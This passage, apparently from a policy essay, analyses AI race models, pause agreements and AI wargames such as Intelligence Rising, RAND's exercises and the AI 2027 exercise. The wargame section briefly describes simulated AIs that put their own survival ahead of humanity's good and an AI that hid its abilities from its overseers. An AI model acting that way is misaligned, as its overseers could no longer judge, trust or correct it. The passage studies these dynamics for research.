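Suppose a rival needs two months to detect cheating and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the rival keeps the agreement, cheating is worth 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 and keeping the agreement is worth 10, so cheating loses 1.2. If the rival cheats, keeping the agreement is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and cheating is worth 8, so keeping the agreement loses 0.8. A laboratory should therefore keep the agreement if it is more than 0.8/(1.2 + 0.8), or 40 percent, sure that its rival will. The table shows this threshold for other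 cases.

| Time needed to detect cheating | Chance of disaster 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45% | 20% | 12% |
| 2 months | 90% | 40% | 23% |
| 4 months | never enough | 80% | 47% |

In this calculation, faster detection, greater danger and more trust can partly replace one another. If the danger is 20 percent, evaluators who shorten detection from four months to one make a pause possible between laboratories that trust each other very little. If the danger is 10 percent and detection takes four months, even complete trust is not enough for a pause. Someone arguing only in words could easily stress the importance of all three without noticing this. Fudenberg and Koh model the same quantities in much more detail.

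Schelling would probably have asked what the laboratories had agreed not to do. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A laboratory that followed Musk's version would appear to be cheating to one that followed Amodei's. The model assumes that laboratories agree on what counts as cheating, and without that agreement the "time needed to detect cheating" has no meaning.

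Limits are easier to enforce when violations can be detected. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. It also questions Amodei's comparison of a limit on AI self-improvement with SALT, the talks that capped Soviet and American missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like any other from outside. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause" as an aim.

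Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before a new model that advances the frontier may help to develop future models, except in safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. An evaluator inside the company can check whether the wait is over. But no number between 14 and 90 is a focal point unless a law or a well-known precedent makes it one, and the exception for safety work invites small evasions of the limit. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, bases the limit on a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails. Developers then know when to stop, provided that they accept the auditor's tests.

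Scott Alexander, a blogger, has argued against urging AI companies that take the danger seriously to stop alone, because they would lose their influence over how others build the technology if the race went on. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people who might be helping to kill everyone should stop, and that resigning from a laboratory while raising the alarm obviously works. By Schelling's reasoning, a company that stops unconditionally has nothing left to offer in exchange for its rivals' restraint, but it does show that it believes its own warnings. A company cannot fully show this by offering to stop only if everyone else does.

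A conditional offer also means little if the person making it cannot carry it out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the AI company employees who signed the July letter on pacing wanted the option to pause later, not a pause now.

A payoff table takes the level of trust as given, but informal reasoning can examine where that trust comes from. Game theorists do model reputation, usually as a probability that a player is of a reliable type, but their equations don't determine which broken promises should lower that probability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI failed to give its safety team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. A rival might see these as proof that neither company's promises are reliable, or as changes of plan that are weak evidence of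 how either would treat a promise under outside supervision.

On the informal account, a pause is most likely to work if it covers something evaluators can see, such as the start of a large training run, and if the first company to stop gives up something its rivals know to be valuable. Anthropic's six weeks count as such a sacrifice only if its rivals believe it could have started training in November.

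## Wargames as a complement to formal race models

Researchers can explore how a rival might interpret a laboratory's pause by having other people play the rival. In a political-military game, players act as governments, companies or individual officials in an invented crisis, and each side's choices change the situation the others face. Players can try anything that those they represent could plausibly do, unlike participants in the online race experiment, who chose between two moves with fixed payoffs.

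### How a game works

The organisers first write a scenario describing events up to the first decision. They then divide the players into teams, usually with different goals and different information. In each round, or move, the members of a team argue about what to do and give their orders to the umpires. The umpires decide what happens, using rules, dice or their own judgement, and tell each team only what it would know in reality. They also introduce events that no team controls, such as an election or an accident. After the last move, the teams meet for a debriefing to explain what they were trying to do. A team may learn only then that its opponent mistook a defensive action for an attack.

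Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, follows this pattern. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among possible technologies. It can keep either decision secret. The facilitator, who acts as umpire, then works out the results of all the teams' decisions together. A team that deploys the most advanced AI in the game rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe.

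### From RAND to the Pentagon

Researchers at RAND invented these games in the early 1950s, and the results depended on who was playing. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their "Cold War Games", while its social scientists held back. Goldhamer and Speier described the social scientists' procedure in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) and considered it useful for teaching, finding new research problems and testing strategies before they were used in the real world.

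The method soon spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a RAND specialist on Central and Eastern Europe took part in an early game. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, reported that people still found it odd for grown men to play such games, but that the military colleges were already experimenting with them. In 1960, MIT ran a game about a crisis with the Soviet Union to see whether players could find American policy options that conventional planning might miss.

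In September 1964, senior officials used one of the Pentagon's SIGMA games on Vietnam to test a plan to bomb the North in gradually heavier steps. The team playing North Vietnam did not give in, and the American team was drawn into a larger war. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign about six months later, with much the same result, so people often cite SIGMA as a warning that officials ignored. However, the umpires had to judge how well North Vietnam would withstand the bombing, so the game's result partly reflected what they already believed. The Pentagon also ran many other games in these years, and people are more likely to remember those that matched later events.

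In June 1983, the wargame Proud Prophet tested American plans for war with the Soviet Union, and the secretary of defense secretly took part. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken wrote that limited nuclear strikes led to all-out nuclear war in the game, and that officials afterwards dropped several ideas for keeping such a war limited. The government has released only parts of the record, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the result depended on the umpires or on particular players.

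Earlier players had been much more cautious. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of games that American officials and experts played between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The two findings are compatible, because a leader may be slow to use nuclear weapons first but unable to stop once someone has used them. But an analyst who knew only one of the findings could badly misjudge nuclear war.

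### Evidence or only ideas?

RAND's staff disagreed about what people could learn from a game. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprints an exchange that the three circulated through RAND's internal mail in 1964. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished it because he thought the issues were still relevant. Levine, the sceptic, argued that a game can be so vivid that its players think they have learned how a crisis would unfold, when they have seen only one of many ways it could. Schelling defended games as a source of ideas. His best-known argument is that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to him, but an opponent may do one of them early in a game.

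The two positions are compatible. A single game can show that intelligent people might find a reason to make a certain move, which is enough for an analyst to consider it. But one game is very little evidence of how often real governments would make that move.

Researchers have since tried to use games for more than generating ideas. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, noted that critics called free-form games unscientific because nobody could replicate them, while games with rigid rules left no room to explore alternatives that the designers had not included. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a game that they could record and rerun with key variables changed. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that political scientists can study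 rare decisions using new games and records of old ones, if they pay attention to who plays and how far the results generalise.

The closest of these to a controlled experiment is a game about cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* lists 580 players in 115 teams, which faced different versions of the same crisis. The sample is still small for statistics because each decision was made by a team, not by individual players. If half of the teams faced a weakness that the other half did not, the difference between the two groups would have to be at least about 26 percentage points for a researcher to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Each team also made only two moves and had no live opponent, so the game lacked the interaction that Schelling valued most.

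### Games about the AI race

Three groups have run most of the known games about advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes an exercise based on *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the president's senior security advisers. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of these exercises across nine scenarios in about a year.

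| Exercise | Runs | Players per run | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43, from September 2020 to July 2024 | usually 8–12 | about 4½ hours |
| *AI 2027* exercise | more than 30 | 8–14 | 4 hours |
| RAND's Day After AGI | 52 by October 2025 | about 13 on average | 2 hours |

RAND has continued, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts its total in the hundreds.

In the wargame Intelligence Rising, technology companies almost always raced when all research was public. Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common actions. In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, sometimes with cyberweapons and in a few games with nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them.

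Pausing before the most advanced systems arrived often led to a better ending. But no team ready to deploy such a system chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. If 40 independent teams had faced the choice, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 7 percent of similar teams would wait.

That figure applies to players, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues give several reasons not to apply it to laboratories. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America. They often portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which is better evidence of how Westerners see China than of what its government is like. Players also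 risked nothing when they rolled the dice. Real companies delayed some systems in 2026, though none of those systems was as advanced as the ones at the end of the game.

Some of the results were also built into the rules. The designers gave teams victory conditions, made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and had companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually reacted too late. AI progress in the game turned out to be more realistic than the designers had intended, but this does not show that the teams behaved realistically.

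The *AI 2027* exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few runs the crisis escalates to a world war. The AI Futures Project says more than a dozen exercises also informed the scenario. The scenario and the later exercises are therefore not independent evidence for each other.

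One player acts as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing this role and rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He admits that a real superintelligence would probably have thought of better plans than his. This weakness is hard to fix because the human player becomes a worse guide to what the AI would do as the AI becomes more capable, and the AI is most capable at the end of the exercise, which is the most important part.

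*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have built AGI and asked the government for help. Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

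In the RAND race model's terms, the players disagreed about A − B, the first-mover advantage, and c, the shared cost of accelerating. In the model, each country has a single view of both. In the game, people on the same side held different views and had to settle on one recommendation. Suppose three officials on a committee of five believe c is 1 and two believe it is 2, and that speed is worth 1.6 to the country if its rival holds back. The committee accelerates under majority rule, but not if everyone must consent.

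Six runs are too few to reliably reveal rare outcomes. If one group in ten would recommend a pre-emptive attack, there is a 53 percent chance that none of six groups would.

RAND's 2026 exercises covered dangers other than a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who dealt with a biological threat. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers while criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. These officials were much closer to the people who would make such decisions than most players of Intelligence Rising. But they faced criminals rather than a competing state, so their choices reveal little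 about racing.

### Adding a move to a model

A modeller has to list the possible moves before solving a game, but wargame players sometimes make moves that would be hard to think of in advance. In one *AI 2027*-style exercise, the AIs were all misaligned but refused to build more powerful successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. Modellers of AI-accelerated research normally assume that the AI will cooperate.

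Players also misread each other, which cannot happen in a model where everyone knows the payoffs. According to a second-hand account of another exercise, an AI that shared human values hid its abilities to make the transition to advanced AI smoother. The Western players noticed it was holding back and concluded it was misaligned.

The attacks by teams in second place show how a wargame can change a model's result. In the earlier RAND example with c = 1, a country gets 6.6 by accelerating alone, 6 if both hold back, 5 if both accelerate and 3.4 by holding back alone. Suppose a country that has held back alone can also attack the leader's project. The attack makes the race even again, which would give each country 5, but it also lowers each payoff by 0.5, to 4.5. The trailing country will attack, because 4.5 is better than 3.4. A country that expects this has no reason to accelerate alone,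 since it would get 4.5 instead of the 6 it gets if both hold back. The option to attack turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

With these payoffs, nobody should need to attack, because the threat is enough. Yet players of Intelligence Rising did attack. One explanation is that the leaders underestimated the danger. In the example, a country accelerates if it thinks the chance of an attack is below about 29 percent, and is then attacked. Another is that the players in second place just wanted to avoid losing a game. A modeller could represent the first explanation by letting countries hold mistaken beliefs. The debriefing could show whether the leaders had expected an attack.

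Some modellers already include such moves. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a model in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the basic version both countries choose sabotage. Later versions add repeated play and pre-emptive strikes.

### Using a model to design a better game

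A model can also show which results of a game come from its design. Many agreements in Intelligence Rising collapsed in the closing minutes. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so the game's fixed length may explain this. The organisers could test this by ending the game at a random time, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in their experiment. If agreements then lasted longer, that would suggest the earlier betrayals had more to do with the fixed length than with AI.

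Equations would also make facilitators more consistent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed slightly in how they judged the safety of an advanced AI system. If one gave a careful team a 90 percent chance of success and another gave it 60 percent, their players would face different risks for the same precautions. A written formula for how much safety a team gains from a given amount of research would remove this difference, and the organisers could vary the formula to see whether players responded.

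A wargame could show what each side does when its rival stops, which has not been observed in the real race. The organisers can simulate this by telling a team that inspectors have confirmed the rival's pause. Suppose they set x, the chance that a careful country beats a reckless one, at 0.3 and c at 2. The RAND model then predicts that a team will accelerate only if the first-mover advantage is above 10. The organisers could tell half the teams that the advantage is 5 and the other half that it is 15, and they could record their predictions before play begins.

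If most teams with an advantage of 5 held back and most of those with an advantage of 15 accelerated, the result would support the model's account of how people weigh the prize against the danger. If both groups accelerated, the debriefing might show that players did not trust the inspectors, or that they thought they were supposed to race because the game was about an AI race.

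## Which objections to arms-race models also apply to AI race models

If players in a wargame race because they think the organisers expect it, the exercise produces the behaviour it was meant to study. Critics of Cold War strategy made a similar complaint about formal models. They also accused modellers of treating governments as single decision-makers, assuming rational players with fixed aims, inventing numbers, choosing convenient assumptions, and leaving out politics and morality.

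### The Cold War critics

According to *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare 2017), few people objected when military analysts first applied game theory to tactics. The backlash began when strategists applied it to war and peace between nations. Some of the critics were leading game theorists, including Oskar Morgenstern, one of the theory's founders, and Anatol Rapoport.

Rapoport was a mathematical biologist who wrote introductions to game theory and ran experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. His main books on conflict were *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) and *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?* (Burns, 1965) describes the second book as criticising theories of rational decision, exposing the pitfalls of strategic thinking and pleading for understanding between the superpowers. A 1970 review of his books in The New York Review of Books quotes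 his view that game theory has "insuperable limitations" as a guide to rational decisions in a conflict. He thought that game theory, like psychology, was useful as a source of insight.

In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Philip Green accused strategists of presenting a political position as a scientific finding, an argument he later developed in *Deadly Logic* (1966). The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had organised Britain's operational research (the scientific study of military operations) during the Second World War, reprinted his 1961 critique of defence thinking in *Studies of War* (1962). Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND Blackett had attacked, recalled in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Blackett blamed game theory for dire effects and considered RAND's studies irrelevant to military affairs. Wohlstetter thought Blackett had misunderstood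 them.

Even Schelling conceded, in the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, that he had been mistaken to hope he could redirect game theory towards practical applications.

### One mind per player

Critics of arms-race models pointed to the armed services and manufacturers that push for new weapons for domestic reasons. Rapoport's *Three Modes of Conflict* recounts that Tolstoy similarly refused to believe that wars start or stop simply because kings want them to.

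Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that each country acts as a single player, with the government setting a national programme and its companies following it. They acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are actually in several overlapping races with different incentives.

The assumption is more doubtful when a government wants to slow down than when it wants to speed up. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that one of President Trump's first acts in office was to cancel an order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. An American government that wanted its companies to follow a cautious programme would first have to restore some of the powers it had given up.

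Laboratories can be divided too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which, according to Fudenberg and Koh, called for American support for international work on ways to control the pace of development. The letter shows that many employees want a way to slow the race. It is weaker evidence that they disagree with their managers, because the heads of several of these companies endorsed pacing two months later.

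A modeller can represent dissent as a reduction in the payoff from accelerating. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, a player gains 0.6 by accelerating if its rival holds back and 1.6 if its rival accelerates. Suppose the players are laboratories, and accelerating also lowers a laboratory's payoff by d because some of its researchers resign. If d is between 0.6 and 1.6, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. If d is above 1.6, a laboratory does best to hold back whatever its rival does.

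However, some divided groups have no consistent preferences for a modeller to represent. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a new system, test it for longer, or offer it only to selected customers.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | release | test | restrict |
| B | test | restrict | release |
| C | restrict | release | test |

Suppose a laboratory's three directors prefer, by two votes to one, releasing to testing, testing to restricting, and restricting to releasing. A model needs a payoff to the laboratory for each option, but no three numbers can match these preferences. What the laboratory does will depend on the order in which the directors vote on the options.

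This objection is weaker against models of firms, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, than against RAND's model of countries, because a firm may have a chief executive who can overrule other decision-makers, and investors judge it largely by its profit. Neither kind of model can predict which faction will win an internal dispute.

### Rational players with fixed aims

According to Green, deterrence theory requires most decision-makers in all the major nuclear powers to act rationally most of the time, and always towards the aims of deterrence. AI race models that rely on threats depend on a similar assumption. Under the grim trigger in the repeated RAND game, one lapse by either country starts a permanent race. If each country has a 5 percent chance of accelerating by mistake in any round, the chance that both hold back for nine rounds is only about 40 percent (0.95^18).

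However, AI modellers have also studied players who are not rational. Developers in Han and colleagues' model copy competitors that earn more, and *Racing to Ruin* includes a firm that never stops. Developers can end up in a race that all of them would prefer to avoid whether they calculate, as in the RAND model, or imitate, as in Han's, so this result does not depend on assuming that they are rational.

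Green also warned that military actions can each look rational in the short run and together lead to nuclear war. This is not an objection to AI race models, because the prisoner's dilemma describes exactly how individually rational choices produce a bad result for everyone.

Experiments can show whether people behave as a model predicts, but critics have long questioned what the results prove. In one of Schelling's experiments, two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two shares, and received the money only if their divisions matched. Many chose an even split. Green objected that the stakes in such games were tiny or imaginary, and that the players shared a culture and felt no hostility towards each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something like real hostility in similar experiments, he reached the opposite conclusion from Schelling about people's ability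 to reach an understanding.

Green's complaint about stakes also applies to Fernández Domingos and Han's online race, where the prize was £2. But they registered their predictions in advance and reported that two of them failed. An AI race model that researchers test this way is better placed than a theory of nuclear deterrence that nobody could test.

Rapoport's experiments bear on whether a laboratory should pause alone. According to The New York Review of Books, more than half of the pairs of men were cooperating steadily after 300 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some players kept cooperating while their opponent defected, and they won the opponent over about 29 percent of the time. A laboratory might have worse odds, because a player who lost a round could try again in the next, but a laboratory that falls behind may not recover.

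The assumption of fixed aims is harder to defend. Green observed that the real game is always changing, so nobody can be sure what it is or even who is playing. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any moment, but not what they value. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and in September its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. A modeller who assumes fixed aims has to explain both decisions by new information or changed circumstances. That may be correct, but Anthropic's leaders may also have changed their aims, which none of these models could have predicted.

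### Invented numbers

Green's main example of invented numbers was the work of Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who studied whether the United States could survive a nuclear war. Kahn's estimates of the deaths in a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, thought it was impossible to quantify the chance that human error, mechanical failure or political misunderstanding would start a nuclear war.

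Kahn's highest figure was 45 times his lowest. Published estimates of the chance of an AI disaster run from 5 to 75 percent. If the danger is spread evenly over 18 months, the highest estimate gives a hazard rate 27 times that of the lowest. The AI estimates come from different forecasters, so their range does not show the same carelessness as Kahn's, but a modeller who picks one of them has almost as much freedom as he had.

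Modellers can reply that their formulas do not depend on particular numbers. The RAND game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. But a government that wants to use the formula has to know whether its own situation meets that condition. The table applies the published estimates to the earlier two-firm example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

| Chance of disaster over 18 months | Hazard per year | Equilibrium in the example |
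|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 10% | 0.07 | Both |
| 25% | 0.19 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |
| 75% | 0.92 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

Someone who accepts the median risk estimates from surveys of AI researchers, which are 5 to 10 percent, cannot tell whether pacing is possible. The objection therefore applies fully to any advice that depends on how dangerous AI is.

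Green's objection to putting numbers on preferences applies less to the financial payoffs in AI races. He accepted that theorists had shown how to do this in principle, but he saw no reason to think that anyone could do it in practice for national survival. Nuclear strategists had no market comparable to the one for AI products, where prices, revenues and customer numbers are evidence about part of each company's payoffs. A researcher with access to company accounts could estimate how much a rival's new model reduces a firm's profit.

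AI modellers know less about the danger they are modelling than nuclear strategists did. Nobody had observed a war between two nuclear powers, but physicists had measured what a single bomb could do. AI researchers have never observed the kind of catastrophe these models describe, and they have no established theory for calculating how likely one is.

Goldstein and Miller proposed the more modest task of classifying the errors that could start a war, to identify the activities most prone to accidents. Abraham and colleagues instead combine misuse, loss of control and great-power war into a single number, c. Modellers who kept the three separate could ask which of them acceleration makes worse without claiming to know how likely any of them is.

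### Adjustable assumptions

Green thought strategists used their models to describe policies they already supported, and that the models did nothing to show the policies were right. He wrote that assumptions "are personal opinions too" until somebody gives a reason to believe them. Smith makes the related point that Richardson's equations are so unspecific that it is unclear what evidence would prove them wrong.

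Abraham and colleagues list 11 changes to their assumptions for future researchers to explore, and either of two of them can eliminate the race. In their model with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the second country benefits so much from the first one's work that coming second is worth 12 instead of 2, accelerating is worth 0.2 × (10 − 12) = −0.4, so a country does best to stay at baseline whatever its rival does. The value is also −0.05 × 8 = −0.4 if B stays at 2 but accelerating causes minor accidents and a public backlash, which delay the accelerating country so much that a rival at baseline has a 55 percent chance of winning.

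Other conclusions are just as sensitive to modelling assumptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues gave luck a larger role, which in some cases reversed Armstrong's advice about secrecy. Tan concludes that danger cannot restrain rivals, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that it can, mainly because they disagree about whether one side's restraint affects the other's behaviour.

The best defence of formal models is that critics can find these assumptions and change them. Rapoport (1957), in *Lewis F. Richardson's mathematical theory of war*, thought Richardson's assumptions were clear enough, and his reasoning rigorous enough, that a critic could judge the whole system by examining its foundations. A politician who says that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world is also making assumptions about A, B and x, but listeners cannot easily vary them to see how the conclusion changes.

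The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust advice that rests on one model, but advice that several different models support deserves more confidence. For example, sharing the prize more equally weakens the incentive to race in the RAND model, Tan's model and Gan's model.

### The disputed finish line

The most important assumption in many AI race models is that somebody can win. Arbel and Tokson reject this, arguing that AI competition has no end point and that knowledge spreads so quickly that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals catch up.

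Google published the design on which today's language models are based in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Competitors can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies distilled its models using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

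If there is no finish line, the first-mover advantage is only the value of a temporary lead. Suppose that each month in the lead is worth 1 more to the leader than to the follower. In the RAND example with x = 0.3 and c = 1, a country whose rival holds back gains by accelerating only if the lead would last more than five months. With a four-month lead, like the gap between o1 and R1, speed is worth 0.8 and the countries face a coordination game.

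Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. They think these leads lasted because they depended on manufacturing skill and enormous investment, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of rivals' researchers. They also consider whether self-improving AI could give the leader a lasting advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. The four months between o1 and R1 are little help in judging this forecast, because neither system could improve itself in this way.

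They concede that a country could win permanently by using a temporary lead to conquer or disable its rival. Whether the race has a finish line therefore depends partly on what the leader is willing to do, which nobody can learn from benchmarks. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Armstrong's model and RAND's, which both require a winner, than for Richardson's equations or Fudenberg and Koh's models, which have no finish line.

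### What the choice of game leaves out

Rapoport accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Green, also a critic of theirs, wrote that they all agreed war was not zero-sum. Either way, the objection does not apply to AI race models. Even at the highest enmity in Armstrong's model, a disaster leaves both teams with nothing, so one team's loss is not the other's gain. Political language about AI comes closer to the zero-sum view. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, makes "dominance" in a global race its main goal.

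Rapoport also suspected, according to The New York Review of Books, that game theory only appears neutral and contains moral assumptions. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral" and present it as an objective way for policymakers to discuss the race. Their algebra is neutral, but they still had to choose which players and options to include, and that choice isn't neutral. They assume that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, so neither can choose a future without it. Green noticed a similar narrowing in the later work of Schelling, who disdained general disarmament. The RAND model also counts only the two countries' payoffs, although a catastrophe would harm people elsewhere. Abraham and colleagues suggest adding more players and allowing for the possibility that AGI never arrives, which would answer part of this criticism.

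A model of firms can leave out even more people. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with a hazard of 0.03 a year, each firm is worth 12.5 years of current profit if both race and 10 if both pace. Both firms do better when both race, but racing carries a 45 percent chance of disaster within 20 years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about society's losses would be more willing to pace.

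The model can show how much harm to other people the firms would have to count before both did better by pacing than by racing. Suppose each firm counts this harm as an extra loss of F years of current profit if a disaster happens. With a discount rate of 0.15, the present value of the expected loss is F × 0.03/(0.15 + 0.03), or F/6. Without this loss, racing was worth 2.5 more than pacing, so both firms are better off pacing if F is above 15. The mathematics can include harm to bystanders, but someone must first decide whose losses count and how heavily.

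The usual defence, which The New York Review of Books attributes to the mathematician Morton Davis, is that players bring their own values and want only a strategy that serves those values. This is reasonable for someone advising one player, but a researcher who recommends what is best for everyone has to state the values behind the recommendation. As a historical example, Smith notes that both Richardson and the engineer Frederick Lanchester described conflict with pairs of differential equations during the First World War, but Lanchester's successors used mathematics to help win wars, while Richardson's used it to help stop them.

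Rapoport also worried about how abstraction affects the people who use it. In *Strategy and Conscience* he remarked that nobody can play chess while thinking of the pieces as living souls. The same concern applies to Tan's model, where the cost of ruin, D, cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The step is correct on Tan's assumptions, but a reader may forget that D stood for the destruction of both countries.

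This objection undermines any claim that a model is neutral about what players should do, though the model can still correctly predict what they will do.

### Does talk of a race cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questions whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. When one country invests more because it believes it is in a race, the other sees a threat and does the same, which gives both countries evidence that the race is real.

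The RAND model shows when this can happen. In the coordination game with c = 2, a country should hold back if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose both countries are 85 percent sure, but speeches about winning the race then lower their confidence to 75 percent. Both now accelerate, and each takes the other's acceleration as proof that it was right to worry. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, the speeches change nothing, because both countries would accelerate however much they trusted each other. So anyone who blames the race on race talk assumes that the countries are playing something like a coordination game.

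Race talk could also change what governments believe about the payoffs. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In the model's terms, he was claiming the value of speed exceeds c, which is the condition for a prisoner's dilemma. If officials on both sides believed this, they would race even if it were false.

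There is good evidence that politicians talk about a race, but less that this talk changes what they do. Arbel and Tokson report that industry lobbyists cited the race with China when they argued for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A company that wanted fewer rules would have had a reason to make this argument whether or not anyone was racing. Arbel and Tokson also say that the race may give laboratories a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Removing that excuse would not remove the laboratories' motive for neglecting it. Arbel and Tokson expect laboratories to be more careful without a national policy of racing, partly to avoid liability. But in Gan's model, laboratories race for a commercial prize without any government telling them to.

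The formal models are harder still to blame, because none of the politicians and lobbyists whom Arbel and Tokson quote cites one. The Cold War critics faced a similar difficulty. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Wohlstetter says the scientist Solly Zuckerman claimed that RAND's work had affected public opinion but had no effect on nuclear arms policy.

A model can mislead people who read only the report's title. Abraham and colleagues called their report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, although they found that the same countries would be in a coordination game if the shared cost were large enough. A policymaker could conclude from the title alone that restraint was hopeless.

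Some recent models show when restraint would hold, and this is the best answer to the charge that models encourage racing. Rivals could also show restraint in earlier models, such as the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is new in deriving restraint from the pursuit of profit, among firms that can watch each other and speed up at any time. If expectations can start a race, a well-known argument that a rival has good reason to hold back might help prevent one.

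The same paper could also encourage a race, because someone who puts the hazard at 0.03 a year can cite it as evidence that two firms with the profits in the example would do better to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect established companies' profits, so talk of restraint can serve private interests as well.
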